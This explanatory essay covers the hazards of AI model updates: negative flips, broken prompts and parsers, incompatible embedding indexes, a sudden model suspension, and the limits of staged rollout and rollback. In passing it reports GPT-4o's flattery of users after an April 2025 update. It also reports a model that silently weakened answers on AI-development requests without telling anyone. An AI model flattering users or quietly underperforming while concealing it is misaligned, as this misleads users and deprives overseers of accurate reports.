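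Negative flips do the most harm where people have learned when to trust a system. Suppose the airline's staff know that the old version's 100 mistakes all concern group bookings. They check every answer about groups and correct all 100 before a passenger sees them. After the update, the assistant makes 20 fewer mistakes in total, but the 40 new ones concern other subjects. Nobody checks those answers, so all 40 mistakes reach passengers.

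In 2019, Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed that an update can make an AI system more accurate and still make the system and its user perform worse together. They proposed retraining with an extra penalty for new errors. An operator that can't retrain the model can tell its staff which kinds of question have switched between right and wrong answers, and have them check a random sample of all answers for a while after each update.

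In 2021 Sijie Yan and colleagues trained image classifiers to avoid negative flips. They used distillation, which trains a new model partly to imitate an old one, but gave extra weight to images the old model had classified correctly, so that the new model would copy fewer of the old model's mistakes. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) links flips to small margins, where the right label leads the next one so narrowly that a slight shift in the model is enough to change the answer. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) reviews other methods, which cap the flip rate during training or keep the old model running and choose between the two models' answers each time.

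Updating a language model can also make it fail at tasks the old version handled correctly. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive releases of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, but its successor, Qwen3, chose the howler monkey. On a set of programming tasks, each of five updates broke between 10 and 17 that the old model had solved. No old model had solved more than 125 of the tasks in the comparison, so each update broke at least 8% of what its old model had solved. Rounding probably explains only a small part of this, since switching number formats in Du and colleagues' experiment rarely changed whether a program passed its tests.

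Sheng and Lu also looked for a signal that would predict a flip, so that an operator could send risky requests back to the old model. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and code, measures of how far the two versions' probabilities differed helped more often. No signal was best for every task or every update. The operator must also keep both models running and have access to their internal numbers, so most customers of commercial APIs cannot use the method.

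### Prompts, parsers and tools

Prompts often contain corrections for a particular model. If the old assistant wrote long answers, the airline may have told it to reply in one sentence. With a new model that is already brief, the same instruction may produce answers that leave out the rebooking fee. The airline can record why it added each instruction. With every new model, it can also do one extra test run per correction, with that correction removed, as Anthropic did with Claude Code's system prompt.

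A *parser* is a program that extracts information from a model's answer. The airline's parser might look for a refund amount and pass it to the booking system. This works as long as the model writes only the number. If the new model writes "120 euros, less a fee of 30", the parser may stop with an error or pick the wrong number. Many APIs let customers supply a schema, a formal description of the fields and types that an answer must contain. A schema prevents most format errors, but it doesn't ensure that the amount is correct, because a field that accepts a number accepts both 120 and 30.

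Other settings depend on the old model in less obvious ways:

- A length limit assumes that answers stay about as long as before. Sheng and Lu had to exclude answers that hit their limit, because the grader would have marked them wrong when the model had only run out of space.
- Software that stores token numbers assumes that each number still stands for the same word-piece. This held for most of the updates in their study, but Llama 3 uses a different vocabulary from Llama 2.
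- Error handling assumes that a failed request looks like a failure. Claude Fable 5 returns a refusal as a successful response, with the refusal marked in a separate field, so a program that checks only the status code will treat it as an answer.

Tools also have schemas, which list each tool's name and arguments. If the owner of the booking tool renames the field "date" to "departure date", the tool will reject calls from a model that still has the old schema in its prompt. The airline will notice this quickly, but it may take longer to notice a change when the model is replaced and the tool stays the same. Suppose the old model always left an optional "notify passenger" field blank, and the new one fills it in. Every call is valid, but the airline starts sending emails that nobody planned.

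Chen and colleagues recommend separating the stage at which a failure becomes visible from the stage that made it possible. The unwanted emails appear while the agent is operating, but they became possible during maintenance, when someone replaced the model without checking its tool calls. The airline could have found the difference by giving recorded requests to both the old and new models and comparing their tool calls without executing them. When a field is renamed, the tool's owner can accept both names until every caller has switched.

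### Graders, classifiers and probes

Many teams use a language model to grade another model's answers. The scores are comparable over time only if the grader stays the same. Suppose the airline replaces both its assistant and its grader. The old grader passed 85% of the old assistant's answers, and the new grader passes 83% of the new assistant's answers. When the new grader scores the old assistant's stored answers, it passes only 80%, so by the same standard the assistant has improved by three percentage points. Regrading stored answers separates the effects of the two replacements, but the new grader may pass more of the new assistant's answers because of their style. People also have to grade a sample to rule this out.

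Safety classifiers have a similar weakness, because operators measure their error rates and set their blocking thresholds using text that earlier models wrote. After an update, the operator should measure missed cases and false alarms on a labelled sample of the new model's answers, then retrain the classifier or reset the threshold if either has risen.

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's internal numbers instead of its text, for instance to estimate whether the model is making a false statement. It multiplies each number by a fixed weight. This assumes that the number in each position keeps its meaning, which is not guaranteed when a new model is trained. In two of the five updates between models of the same family that Sheng and Lu studied, the vector of internal numbers changed length, so a probe for the old model would not have run on the new one. If the length stays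 the same, the probe still returns a score, but only a test on labelled examples will show whether the score means anything. The usual remedy is to fit a new probe to each new model and measure that probe's accuracy.

### Why old and new embeddings don't mix

Document search has this problem in its purest form. It usually relies on an *embedding model*, which turns a text into a vector of several hundred numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The airline encodes its documents once and stores the vectors in a *vector index*. When a passenger asks a question, the system encodes the question and returns the documents whose vectors have the highest inner product with it. (To calculate an inner product, multiply the numbers in matching positions and add the results.)

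An example with two numbers per vector shows why an index works only with the model that built it:

| Text | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Rebooking page | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Baggage page | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Question about rebooking | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

In this example, the new model's vectors are the old ones turned by 90 degrees. When the same model encodes the question and the pages, the question scores 1 against the rebooking page and 0 against the baggage page. If the airline encodes the question with the new model but searches the old index, those scores are swapped. Training determines how a model's vectors compare with each other, and turning them all by the same angle doesn't change those comparisons, so two equally good models can use completely different coordinates. The index rejects the new vectors with an error if they have a different number of dimensions from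 the old ones. Otherwise, the search returns the wrong pages without warning.

In *Drift-Adapter*, Vejendla (2025) tested queries from a new model on the old model's index, using databases of a million items. On three text collections, recall in the top ten results (the share of the right documents that appear there) was only 59% to 72% of what the new model achieved with its own index. Even these figures seem too high, because models with unrelated coordinates should do little better than chance. In the text experiments, the old model's vectors also have 384 numbers while the new model's have 768, and Vejendla doesn't explain how the new model's queries could search the old index.

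### Rebuilding or reusing an index

The reliable remedy is to encode every document again with the new model and build a new index. Vejendla estimates that encoding a billion items would take three to six weeks on one data-centre GPU, or five to ten hours on 100 GPUs, and that building the index would take another two to three weeks of processor time. At the same rate, one GPU would encode a million items in less than an hour and an airline's 5,000 passages in seconds. Another table in the paper gives about 100 GPU-hours for a million items, which matches this rate only if the database is a hundred times larger. The operator also has to store two indexes and write every new document to both until it retires the old one.

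For a large collection, an *adapter* promises to postpone this work. It is a small function that translates a new query vector into the old model's coordinates. The simplest kind is a rotation *R*, chosen to minimise the sum of

‖*a* − *Rb*‖²

over a sample of documents, where *a* is a document's old vector and *b* its new one. In the example above, *R* would turn the new vectors back by 90 degrees. Vejendla trained adapters on 20,000 documents and recovered 95% to 99% of the new model's recall on text. The best kind, a small neural network, added about eight millionths of a second to each query.

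Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Bill Falls*, object that this is the wrong comparison. An operator can always keep using the old model with the old index, so an adapter is worth having only if it beats that. In one of their upgrades, recall was 83.4% with the old model and 88.1% with the new one. The old model already reached 94.7% of the new one's recall, so an adapter that reached 94% would have made search worse than not upgrading. The best adapter reached 64%. Across 15 pairs of models, adapters beat the old model on only one, by less than half a percentage point.

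The two papers report very different results for how well adapters work. One likely reason is that Vejendla used whole documents as queries and counted whatever the new model retrieved as correct, while Zhao and colleagues mostly used real search questions with human judgements of relevance. It seems less likely that Zhao and colleagues implemented the method incorrectly, because their version of the rotation reached 98% on one pair of models for code. Their results are closer to what a search service needs, and the objection about the baseline holds whichever figures are right.

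Zhao and colleagues had more success with *window re-ranking*:

1. The old model encodes the query, and the old index returns a window of, say, 50 candidates.
2. The new model encodes any candidates that it hasn't encoded before.
3. The system ranks the candidates by their new vectors and keeps those vectors for later.
4. A background job encodes the remaining documents until the new index is complete.

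In the same upgrade, this brought recall to within about a quarter of a point of the new model's after encoding 26% of a million passages. The operator can estimate that share in advance. If 6,980 queries each drew 50 passages at random, they would touch

1 − (1 − 50/1,000,000)⁶⁹⁸⁰ = 29.5%

of the collection. Real queries touched 25% to 27%, because popular passages appear in many windows. The price is a delay for users, since encoding 50 passages took between 31 and 187 milliseconds on the researchers' GPU. The operator still has to encode everything before it can retire the old index, so all these methods postpone the work without reducing it. Vejendla also describes the adapter as a way to defer the cost.

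*Backward-compatible training* avoids re-indexing by making the new model's vectors comparable with the old ones from the start, but it usually requires control over the model's training. *Multi-modal Knowledge Preserving Adapter for Embedding Backward Compatibility* (2026) instead trains only an add-on to a finished model, and identifies the main difficulty as keeping what the new model has learned while forcing its vectors to match the old ones. Vejendla similarly objects that compatible training may limit a new model to keep an old index usable.

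An adapter may be most useful when the old embedding model is no longer available, because the company then can't encode new questions for its old index. Vejendla says an adapter can't be trained in this case, which seems too pessimistic. The index already contains the old vectors, so a company that has kept its documents only needs to encode a sample of them with the new model to train one.

A complete rebuild removes the mismatch between vectors, but the new search can still lose documents that the old one found. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) replaced BM25, a standard method that ranks passages by the words they share with the query, with three neural search models. On 3,452 questions about Wikipedia, one model raised the number with a relevant passage in the top ten from 1,600 to 2,959. It succeeded on 1,422 questions where BM25 had failed, but failed on 63 where BM25 had succeeded.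 On 648 financial questions, another model gained 184 successes and lost 28, or 9% of BM25's successes. When only the top passage counted, the models lost between 9% and 38% of BM25's successes, depending on the model and the collection.

Some of these losses may not be real, because the judges never rated most passages and a good but unrated passage counts as a miss. Combining the old and new rankings reduced the losses. For one model on the Wikipedia questions, a combined list of ten passages cut the number of broken questions from 97 to 23 but lowered the net gain from 1,177 to 873. On another collection, taking passages alternately from the two rankings reduced the losses and increased the gain.

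### A model withdrawn within hours

Customers usually have weeks or months to deal with these connections before a model retires, but in June 2026 they had less than five hours. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. The order required it to suspend access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer but kept its other models available.

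Willison (2026) was running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. It got a normal reply just before 9:58 pm and an error at 9:59 pm. The error message included an instruction to switch to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that access would begin to return on 1 July, almost three weeks later.

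The damage was probably small. Forrester's *Total Recall* points out that most enterprises had not yet meaningfully built Fable 5 into their products. If the order had come a year after release, far more prompts, parsers and staff routines would have depended on the model. The episode also exposed a risk that retirement schedules don't cover, because neither the customers nor Anthropic chose the date.

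Fable 5 also came back with a changed configuration. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Restores Access To Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had added new classifiers to block more cybersecurity tasks. If a customer's software did legitimate security work, the same requests could therefore have succeeded on 11 June and failed on 1 July under the same model name.

### What pinning and abstraction layers protect

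A customer that pins a model keeps the weights to which it has fitted its prompts, parsers, graders and habits. Pinning protects nearly all the connections until the provider withdraws the model, but the provider can still change what surrounds the weights. AI Central's *Grounded* reports that at launch, Fable 5's classifiers sent requests about subjects such as biology and cybersecurity to Opus 4.8 and told the user. For requests that seemed to involve developing advanced language models, the system weakened Fable 5's answers without telling anyone. Anthropic apologised within two days and promised to make all such substitutions visible.

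An *abstraction layer* is software that gives an application one interface to many models, which lets the application switch models by changing a setting. After the suspension, security specialists recommended such designs in IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?*. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security suggested a mix of frontier, older and open-weight models. Cosmic's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* claims that its platform moved customers' agents from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 with no downtime. Cosmic is promoting its own product, and an agent that keeps running may not work as well as before. The platform's automatic switch also stays with the same provider, so it would not help if that provider's whole service failed.

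Some layers return an error instead of switching to another model. LLM Gateway stopped offering Fable 5 and attributed this to a usage-policy matter with its supplier. Its automatic routing then skipped the model, but applications that had pinned it got an error. LLM Gateway suggested two older Claude models as replacements because they also support long inputs, tools and structured output. A request will probably run on a model with those features, but a prompt written for Fable 5 may not produce a good answer. An error is probably better than an automatic switch for a program that pays refunds, but worse for one that answers general questions.

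| What depends on the model | Pinned model | Abstraction layer with automatic switching |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Protected until the model is withdrawn | Exposed: the same prompt goes to a different model |
| Parsers and tool schemas | Mostly protected, though the API can still change | Format partly protected, content exposed |
| Vector index | Protected until the embedding model is withdrawn | Exposed: the new vectors won't match |
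| Graders, classifiers and probes | Protected, except those the provider controls | Exposed until someone tests or refits them |
| Users' habits | Mostly protected | Exposed, especially if nobody tells users |
| Continued service after a sudden withdrawal | Exposed | Protected if the replacement is still available |

The airline can use both by pinning its main model and keeping a complete second configuration ready, with its own prompt, parser settings and thresholds. It has to test both whenever it changes either. A backup embedding model for document search needs its own index, which has to be built before an emergency. Keyword search is easier to keep in reserve because it needs no embedding model, but its quality varies with the collection. In Irankhah and Arif's tests, BM25 put a relevant passage in the top ten for 88% of questions in one Wikipedia collection and only 46% in another.

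## Whether frequent small changes with staged rollout and rollback are safe

Much of the software industry has come to believe that releasing small changes often is safer than changing a system rarely, a practice engineers call *continuous delivery*. Gene Kim, who has written several books on the subject, describes its origins in the foreword to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025). A little over a decade ago, he writes, a deployment often involved hundreds of manual steps and still caused chaos, so companies dared to make only one a year. In 2013 he and his colleagues found that several deployments a day were practical, and that reliability seemed to require smaller and more frequent ones. By 2015 Amazon was making 136,000 a day. The research programme, now called DORA, has been part of Google Cloud since 2018.

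The argument for continuous delivery has four premises:

1. Small changes are easier to test than large ones, and easier to diagnose when they fail.
2. A staged rollout limits how many people a bad change can harm.
3. Faults show up quickly once people use the new version.
4. Rollback restores the earlier state.

So a steady stream of small changes does less harm than an occasional large one.

The argument for small, staged changes doesn't require every change to be sound. Suppose a service has 10,000 users and its engineers have written 20 changes, each with a 5% chance of containing a serious fault. On average one of the 20 is faulty, however the engineers release them. If they release all 20 to everyone at once and take two days to find and repair the fault, the exposure is 480,000 user-hours. If they release the changes one at a time, give each to 1% of users first (the canary group),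 and notice and reverse the faulty one within two hours, the exposure is 200 user-hours. The whole gain comes from exposing fewer people for less time, so the argument depends heavily on the canary group, quick detection and rollback all working.

### The cost of changing rarely

A finished repair waits about six weeks on average if a team releases every three months, and three or four days if it releases weekly. If the repair closes a security hole, attackers can exploit the hole throughout the wait. GitLab's *Forrester Wave DevOps Platforms Q4 2026* cites a Verizon report in which organisations took a median of 43 days to fix vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be exploiting, up from 32 days a year earlier. GitLab sells tools for testing and releasing software, so it has a reason to publicise the figure, but Verizon measured it. The figure doesn't show how much of the delay came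 from slow release schedules and how much from the number of new vulnerabilities.

Waiting also makes the eventual change larger. An operator who has skipped several releases may have to install them all at short notice because the newest one contains an urgent patch.

Staged rollout also delays repairs. If an operator rolls out a security patch to a fleet at a steady pace over two weeks, the average machine stays vulnerable for a week after the rollout begins. An operator who knows an attack is under way may reasonably shorten the stages and accept a greater risk from the patch itself.

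### Batch size

Releasing changes one at a time makes faults easier to diagnose, but it doesn't reduce the number of possible interactions. Twenty changes released together contain 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, any of which might interact badly. Separate releases eventually produce the same 190 pairs, because each new change runs alongside all the earlier ones. If a new fault appears after the twentieth separate release, either that change is faulty by itself or it clashes with one of the 19 others, and removing it fixes the fault in both cases. If the fault appears after a batch of 20, the engineers have 20 single changes and 190 pairs to suspect.

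Engineers can still search a batch of 20 changes quickly by *bisection*. They apply the first ten changes and run the test that shows the fault. If the test fails, the faulty change is among those ten; otherwise it is among the rest. Each test roughly halves the number of possible changes, from 20 to 10, 5, 3, 2 and 1, so five tests are enough. If two changes cause the fault only in combination, finding both takes about ten tests. The same search finds the later change, and a second search, with that change kept in place, finds the earlier one.

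Bisection needs a reliable test. It works well for crashes. For the airline's drop in accuracy from 80% to 77%, a test with 2,900 questions per version misses the drop 20% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time. The chance that five such tests are all correct is between 33% and 77%, depending on how many of the tested versions include the faulty change.

Small releases can even make this kind of fault harder to find. If the three-point drop is the sum of 20 drops of 0.15 points, each from a separate change, the airline would need about 1.1 million questions per version to detect any one of them reliably. Comparing the versions before and after all 20 changes would still take only 2,900 questions per version, which is another reason to keep comparing the current version with a much earlier one.

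A small code change can have large effects. Vashishtha describes a firmware update that lowered the default power limit of each accelerator to keep a full rack within its power budget. Every component test passed, but when his team tested the complete system, each step of a standard training benchmark took 5% longer, and the release failed its performance check. The firmware team had expected and accepted the slowdown, but nobody had told the people responsible for the check. Vashishtha's team shipped the previous firmware instead and lost three days. OpenAI didn't announce its April 2025 update to GPT-4o in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It later concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch.

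In another of Vashishtha's examples, a program collected an inventory from every accelerator card in a machine. It put the data into a fixed-size buffer that it never cleared between cards. A new version made each card's data about three times larger, and the buffer overflowed on the biggest machines. As a hypothetical example, if the buffer holds 100 units and each card's data grows from 4 units to 12, a machine with 16 cards goes from 64 units to 192 and overflows, while one with 8 cards goes from 32 to 96 and still fits. An engineer who tests one card, or even a machine with eight, won't see the fault.

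Both examples are reasons to test the exact combination that will ship, which is difficult if every component is updated separately. This is one reason Vashishtha's team bundles its updates into large releases instead of following the small-batch rule. Another is that each release needs days on a test fleet and two weeks to cross the real one, and some updates require a reboot. Six components released one after another, at two weeks each, would take twelve weeks, by which time the first would be out of date. Small batches make sense when each release is quick and causes little disruption, as it does for a prompt or a web page.

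Operators can also stage a large release and roll it back, but rolling back a batch of 20 changes removes the 19 good ones along with the bad one. If one of the 19 closes a security hole, the operator has to choose between keeping the fault and reopening the hole.

### What a canary group can reveal

Vashishtha's team updates its fleet region by region, starting with a small pilot zone and finishing with the largest zones. No two zones in the same region change on the same day, and the schedule avoids holiday freezes and other releases in progress. If health measurements show a problem at any point, the automation stops the rollout and alerts a person.

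One firmware rollout stopped automatically after six days because too many machines in one zone had rebooted uncleanly. The cause was a hardware hang the team already knew about, not the new firmware. The machines had been stuck for hours before the update reached them, and the reboot only made this visible. The team changed the check to exclude machines that were unhealthy before the update, resumed the rollout, and finished nine days later.

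Suppose a zone has 1,000 machines and a limit of 2% unclean reboots. If 25 machines were already stuck and the update breaks three more, the measured rate is 2.8% and the rollout stops. Excluding the 25 lowers the rate to 0.3%. Vashishtha concludes that operators should compare a machine's health with its own state before the change. The lesson seems right, but an engineer who loosens a check in the middle of a rollout could also be explaining away a real fault. In Vashishtha's case, the engineers could rule this out only because they had records from before the update.

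A canary group can also miss a fault. Vashishtha says that health checks in production catch obvious failures, such as a machine that doesn't come back after its reboot. Many important faults appear only when hundreds of chips communicate under full load, or after hours of sustained work, so a pilot rack can pass without showing them. His team therefore runs every release on dedicated test fleets for several days first, with stress tests of memory and of communication between chips. Updating the largest zones last protects the most machines from ordinary faults, but the operator won't find faults that depend on size until the end of the rollout.

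Detecting a rare fault takes a large canary group or a long wait. If the airline's assistant has 10,000 conversations a day and a new version goes to 1% of them, the canary group has 100 conversations a day. A fault that affects one conversation in 1,000 has only a 10% chance of appearing on the first day. The airline would wait a month for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With a canary group of 10%, the wait would be three days.

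Making the group smaller doesn't by itself reduce the harm from such a fault. If staff need to see ten cases before they recognise a pattern, ten passengers will be affected whether this takes one day or 100. A smaller group does reduce harm when people notice each case late. If every case takes a week to come to light, a 1% canary group will produce 0.7 cases on average in that week, while a full release will produce 70. But this helps only if the airline keeps the new version at 1% for the whole week. If it moves to the next stage after a day, most of the harm will happen before the first complaint arrives. Each stage therefore has to last longer than a fault takes to become visible.

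### OpenAI's outage of December 2024

OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* describes how a change on 11 December 2024 spread through the company's whole fleet before its effects appeared. OpenAI ran its services on hundreds of clusters, groups of machines managed by a program called Kubernetes. Each cluster has a *data plane*, which does the work, such as running models, and a *control plane*, which administers the machines. The change was a new telemetry service (a program that collects measurements), which OpenAI wrote to measure the control planes better and make its services more reliable.

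Engineers installed the service in a staging cluster, a test copy of the real environment, on 10 December and saw no problems. The next day, the deployment system applied it to every cluster between 2:51 and 3:20 pm, though the narrative part of the report gives the time of deployment as 3:12. The service made every machine in a cluster send resource-intensive requests to the control plane, and the work needed for each request grew with the size of the cluster. A cluster with 100 times as many machines would send 100 times as many requests, each needing about 100 times as much work, so the load would be about 10,000 times greater. The staging cluster was too small to show this. The engineers had checked how much processor time and memory the service used in every cluster, but not how much load it put on the control plane.

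Even in the large clusters, the fault took a while to show. OpenAI's programs find each other through DNS, a directory of addresses that depended on the control plane. Each machine kept copies of recent addresses, so its programs kept working after the control plane failed. Services lost contact with each other only when those copies expired over the next 20 minutes. Machines then sent more requests to the DNS servers, which increased the load on the control planes.

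The first alert came at 3:13 pm, 22 minutes into a 29-minute rollout. If the rollout proceeded at a steady pace, three quarters of the clusters already had the new service by then. Customers began to notice at 3:16, and OpenAI identified the cause in the same minute. But engineers needed the control planes to remove the service, and these were too overloaded to respond. The engineers simultaneously shrank clusters, blocked network access to the control planes and gave the control planes more capacity, until they regained access. The first cluster recovered at 4:36, 80 minutes after OpenAI identified the cause, and the last at 7:38.

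A defender of continuous delivery can fairly reply that OpenAI had not staged the rollout carefully enough. If it had installed the service in one large cluster and waited an hour, it would probably have lost only that cluster for a few hours. OpenAI drew much the same conclusion and promised phased rollouts for all infrastructure changes, with monitoring of both the services and the control planes. It also promised tests in which it would release bad changes on purpose to see whether its systems caught them.

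The lockout is a separate weakness. Slower stages would have confined it to fewer clusters but would not have prevented it. OpenAI had working tools for reversing a bad deployment, and its alerts fired before customers noticed anything, but the tools failed because they depended on the part of the system that the change had broken. OpenAI said it would build an emergency route for such cases into the control planes. An operator can look for the same weakness in advance by asking, for every change, whether the tools for undoing it would still work if the change went as badly as possible.

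### Faults that appear slowly

The outage was obvious within minutes of reaching users, but GPT-4o's flattery took longer to notice. OpenAI started that rollout on Thursday 24 April 2025, finished it on Friday, and knew by Sunday that the model wasn't behaving as intended. A larger or longer trial before launch might not have helped, because the trial measured users' approval, which the flattery increased.

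Other faults have lasted much longer. Anthropic's routing error of August 2025 began by affecting 0.8% of requests, about the size of a canary group, but lasted a month before the company deployed a fix. Claude Code's lower effort setting stayed in place for 34 days.

Frequent releases make slow faults harder to diagnose. If some part of a system changes every ten days, three more changes will have arrived by the time anyone notices a fault that takes 34 days to detect. At Cursor's fastest pace of one checkpoint every five hours, there would be 163. The main advantage of releasing changes one at a time is that engineers can assume the newest change caused a fault. With slow faults they lose that advantage and have to search through a batch of changes, and users' behaviour and the outside world may also have changed in the meantime.

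Kim argues in his foreword that feedback has to become faster as AI speeds up the writing of code. He cites a rule from control theory that a controller must work at least twice as fast as the system it controls. He calls this the Nyquist stability criterion, but it is closer to the Nyquist sampling theorem, which specifies how often one has to measure a signal to reconstruct it. Automated tests can provide feedback this fast on faults they can detect, but they can speed up the discovery of bad advice only if somebody has already thought to test for it.

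### What rollback restores

OpenAI took about 24 hours to roll back GPT-4o because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems across the deployment. Late on Sunday, before the rollback began, it had reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt. This is good evidence for one part of the continuous-delivery argument, that a company able to release a small change within hours can respond quickly to faults, including faults in layers that take much longer to reverse.

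For several days before the rollback, people had received answers that encouraged their doubts or impulses, and some may have acted on those answers. Restoring the old model can't undo that. It also leaves the flattering answers in users' conversation histories, where the restored model may read them as part of its prompt.

Vashishtha lists three obstacles to rolling back updates on hardware: some updates take effect only after a reboot, some change stored state in ways that aren't simple to reverse, and an old version of one component may not work with a newer version of another already installed. His team therefore tests rollback as thoroughly as the update itself. It moves test machines to the new release and back 20 times over four days, and the release can't go out until both directions work without errors.

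By the calculation for failure-free trials, 20 clean cycles on a single machine would only support a failure rate below about 14%. Running them on 100 test machines would give 2,000 cycles, which would support a rate below 0.15% if the cycles are independent. On a fleet of 30,000 machines, that could still mean 45 failed rollbacks. The cycles on one machine are probably not independent, but repeating them is partly meant to expose problems that build up from one cycle to the next. A program that leaves a little data behind after every update, like the buffer that nobody cleared, may work at first but fail on the fifteenth update.

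For AI agents, the more serious limit is that rollback doesn't undo what the system has already done in the outside world. If a new version of the airline's assistant pays 50 refunds to the wrong people, restoring the old version won't get the money back. Rollback also restores the earlier version's known faults. An operator who rolls back a security update brings back a vulnerability that attackers may have learned about from the update.

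### What the data on faster teams show

The effect of frequent small changes is hard to isolate because companies that release more often usually differ in other ways. Recent research has instead looked at what happens when AI tools increase the amount of code people write. This tests whether a company can change its software faster without causing more failures, but not whether small changes are safer than large ones.

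DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 technology workers in June and July 2025 and found that AI use was associated with both higher throughput and higher instability in software releases. Throughput covers how long a change takes to reach users, how often a team deploys, and how quickly it recovers from a failed deployment. Instability covers the share of deployments that need immediate intervention and the share made only to repair an incident. In the 2024 survey, AI use was associated with worse throughput and worse stability, so only the throughput result improved in 2025.

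The figures are estimates based on what respondents said about their own work. As RedMonk (2025) quotes the report, DORA compares two people with the same traits, environment and processes, and estimates that the one who uses AI more will *report* more instability. The survey can't rule out that teams with unstable software turn to AI for help, or that AI use and instability have a common cause. The finding on instability is more credible because Google sells AI coding tools and so has a reason to play down bad news about them. DORA's lead, Harvey (2025), repeated the finding in *DORA 2025*, writing that AI often improves throughput at the cost of stability.

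DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) is more hopeful, and expects most organisations to go through a temporary period of instability and lower productivity, followed by growth. Meanwhile, developers spend more time checking generated code, which the report calls a verification tax, and testing and approval have to expand to handle the extra volume. This plausibly explains why faster coding could make releases less stable, and it agrees with Kim's view that controls must speed up too. But DORA offers the report as a framework for planning investments, with many assumptions that each company has to adjust. The report doesn't follow teams over time to show that the instability goes away.

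Some figures that circulate alongside DORA's come from companies with products to sell. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* says that developers with AI assistants completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests, while their organisations' delivery measures stayed flat. (A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before merging it.) These figures come from Faros's own data, which it published two months before DORA's report, though a reader could easily take them for DORA's results. The flat delivery measures also differ from DORA's finding that throughput rose.

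CircleCI (2026), which sells automated testing, analysed about 28 million runs of its customers' test and release workflows. Average daily runs rose 59% in a year, but most of the increase came from the fastest teams. The top 5% rose from 6.8 to 13.4 runs a day, while the median team rose only 4% and the slowest quarter showed no measurable increase. A run is an automated check and doesn't necessarily lead to a release, but reports of a general acceleration seem to apply only to a minority of teams.

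The most detailed study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one mid-sized software firm. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within a year, measured by the pull requests each engineer merged per month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By the researchers' main estimate, AI use accounts for an increase of about 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

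This is encouraging because it suggests that speed need not cause breakage. It is weaker support for continuous delivery, because the changes became larger as well as more frequent, with the median pull request growing from 35 to 61 lines. The company was also unusually well suited to AI, with no limits on spending for the tools and many recently created code repositories.

The number of faults can also rise while the share of changes that are reversed stays stable. He and colleagues estimate that reversals per developer rose 40% while all pull requests rose 80%, so there were more reversals even though the average change had become less likely to need one. Users are affected by the total number of faults, whatever share of the changes they make up. If a company makes 136,000 deployments a day, as Amazon did in 2015, and only one in 10,000 causes trouble, about 14 deployments will still cause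 trouble every day.

Human review didn't keep up with the number of pull requests, which grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Given the larger total, this means the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. People also commented less on the changes they did review. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, although reviewers still commented on more changes than before because the total had grown.

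Whether this matters depends on faults that the study wasn't designed to count. He and colleagues warn that reversals and early bug fixes miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems. Developers reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem and traces it to that change. DORA's measures of instability have the same gap, since they count deployments that needed immediate intervention or followed an incident. A change that makes a model slightly more flattering, or slowly makes a codebase harder to understand, could leave all these numbers unchanged, so the studies mostly measure the faults that continuous delivery handles best.

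The two sets of results on stability may also conflict less than they seem to. DORA asked people at many companies about deployments that went wrong, while He and colleagues counted reversed code changes at one well-equipped firm. A company can have more failed deployments while reversing the same share of its changes, for instance if its engineers repair most failures with a new change. A direct test of the argument would need to follow individual releases from the canary group to the full rollout, which neither study did.

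### Which faults the argument covers

The case for continuous delivery is very strong when faults are obvious, appear quickly and can be reversed. If a serving engine crashes on start-up, a parser stops with an error or a machine doesn't reboot, the operator will usually see the fault in the canary group and can fix it by restoring the old version. For faults like these, infrequent releases delay repairs and add little safety.

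The benefit is much smaller for faults that take a long time to recognise. In the service with 10,000 users, suppose a fault takes 30 days to recognise and the operator rolls the change out steadily over two weeks. Users are exposed for 230,000 user-days, compared with 300,000 if everyone had received the change at once. Staging prevents less than a quarter of the harm, whereas in the earlier example small, staged releases prevented nearly all of it. It might prevent even less in practice, because a fault that reaches fewer people at first may take longer to recognise.

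To catch faults that appear slowly, an operator can keep a small group of users on an older version for a month or more after everyone else has moved on, and compare the two groups on outcomes that take time to appear, such as how often people come back with the same problem. This requires extra machines, and the users who stay behind miss the improvements. The older version also still needs security patches, so those can't be held back. Returning to large, rare releases wouldn't solve the problem, since a slow fault in a batch of 20 changes reaches everyone too.

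Rollback can't undo the harm from an irreversible fault, so operators need other precautions. A canary group still helps if the fault is noticed quickly. If the airline's new assistant sends refunds to the wrong people and the first complaint comes within an hour, a 1% rollout keeps the number of wrong payments small. The usual protections do little when a fault is both irreversible and hard to notice, such as a slow leak of passengers' bookings. The operator then has to limit what the new version can do before releasing it, for example by restricting which bookings it can read. Sometimes the operator can also make an action reversible. If the airline holds every refund for a day before paying it, staff have a day to catch mistakes, though honest customers also wait a day longer.

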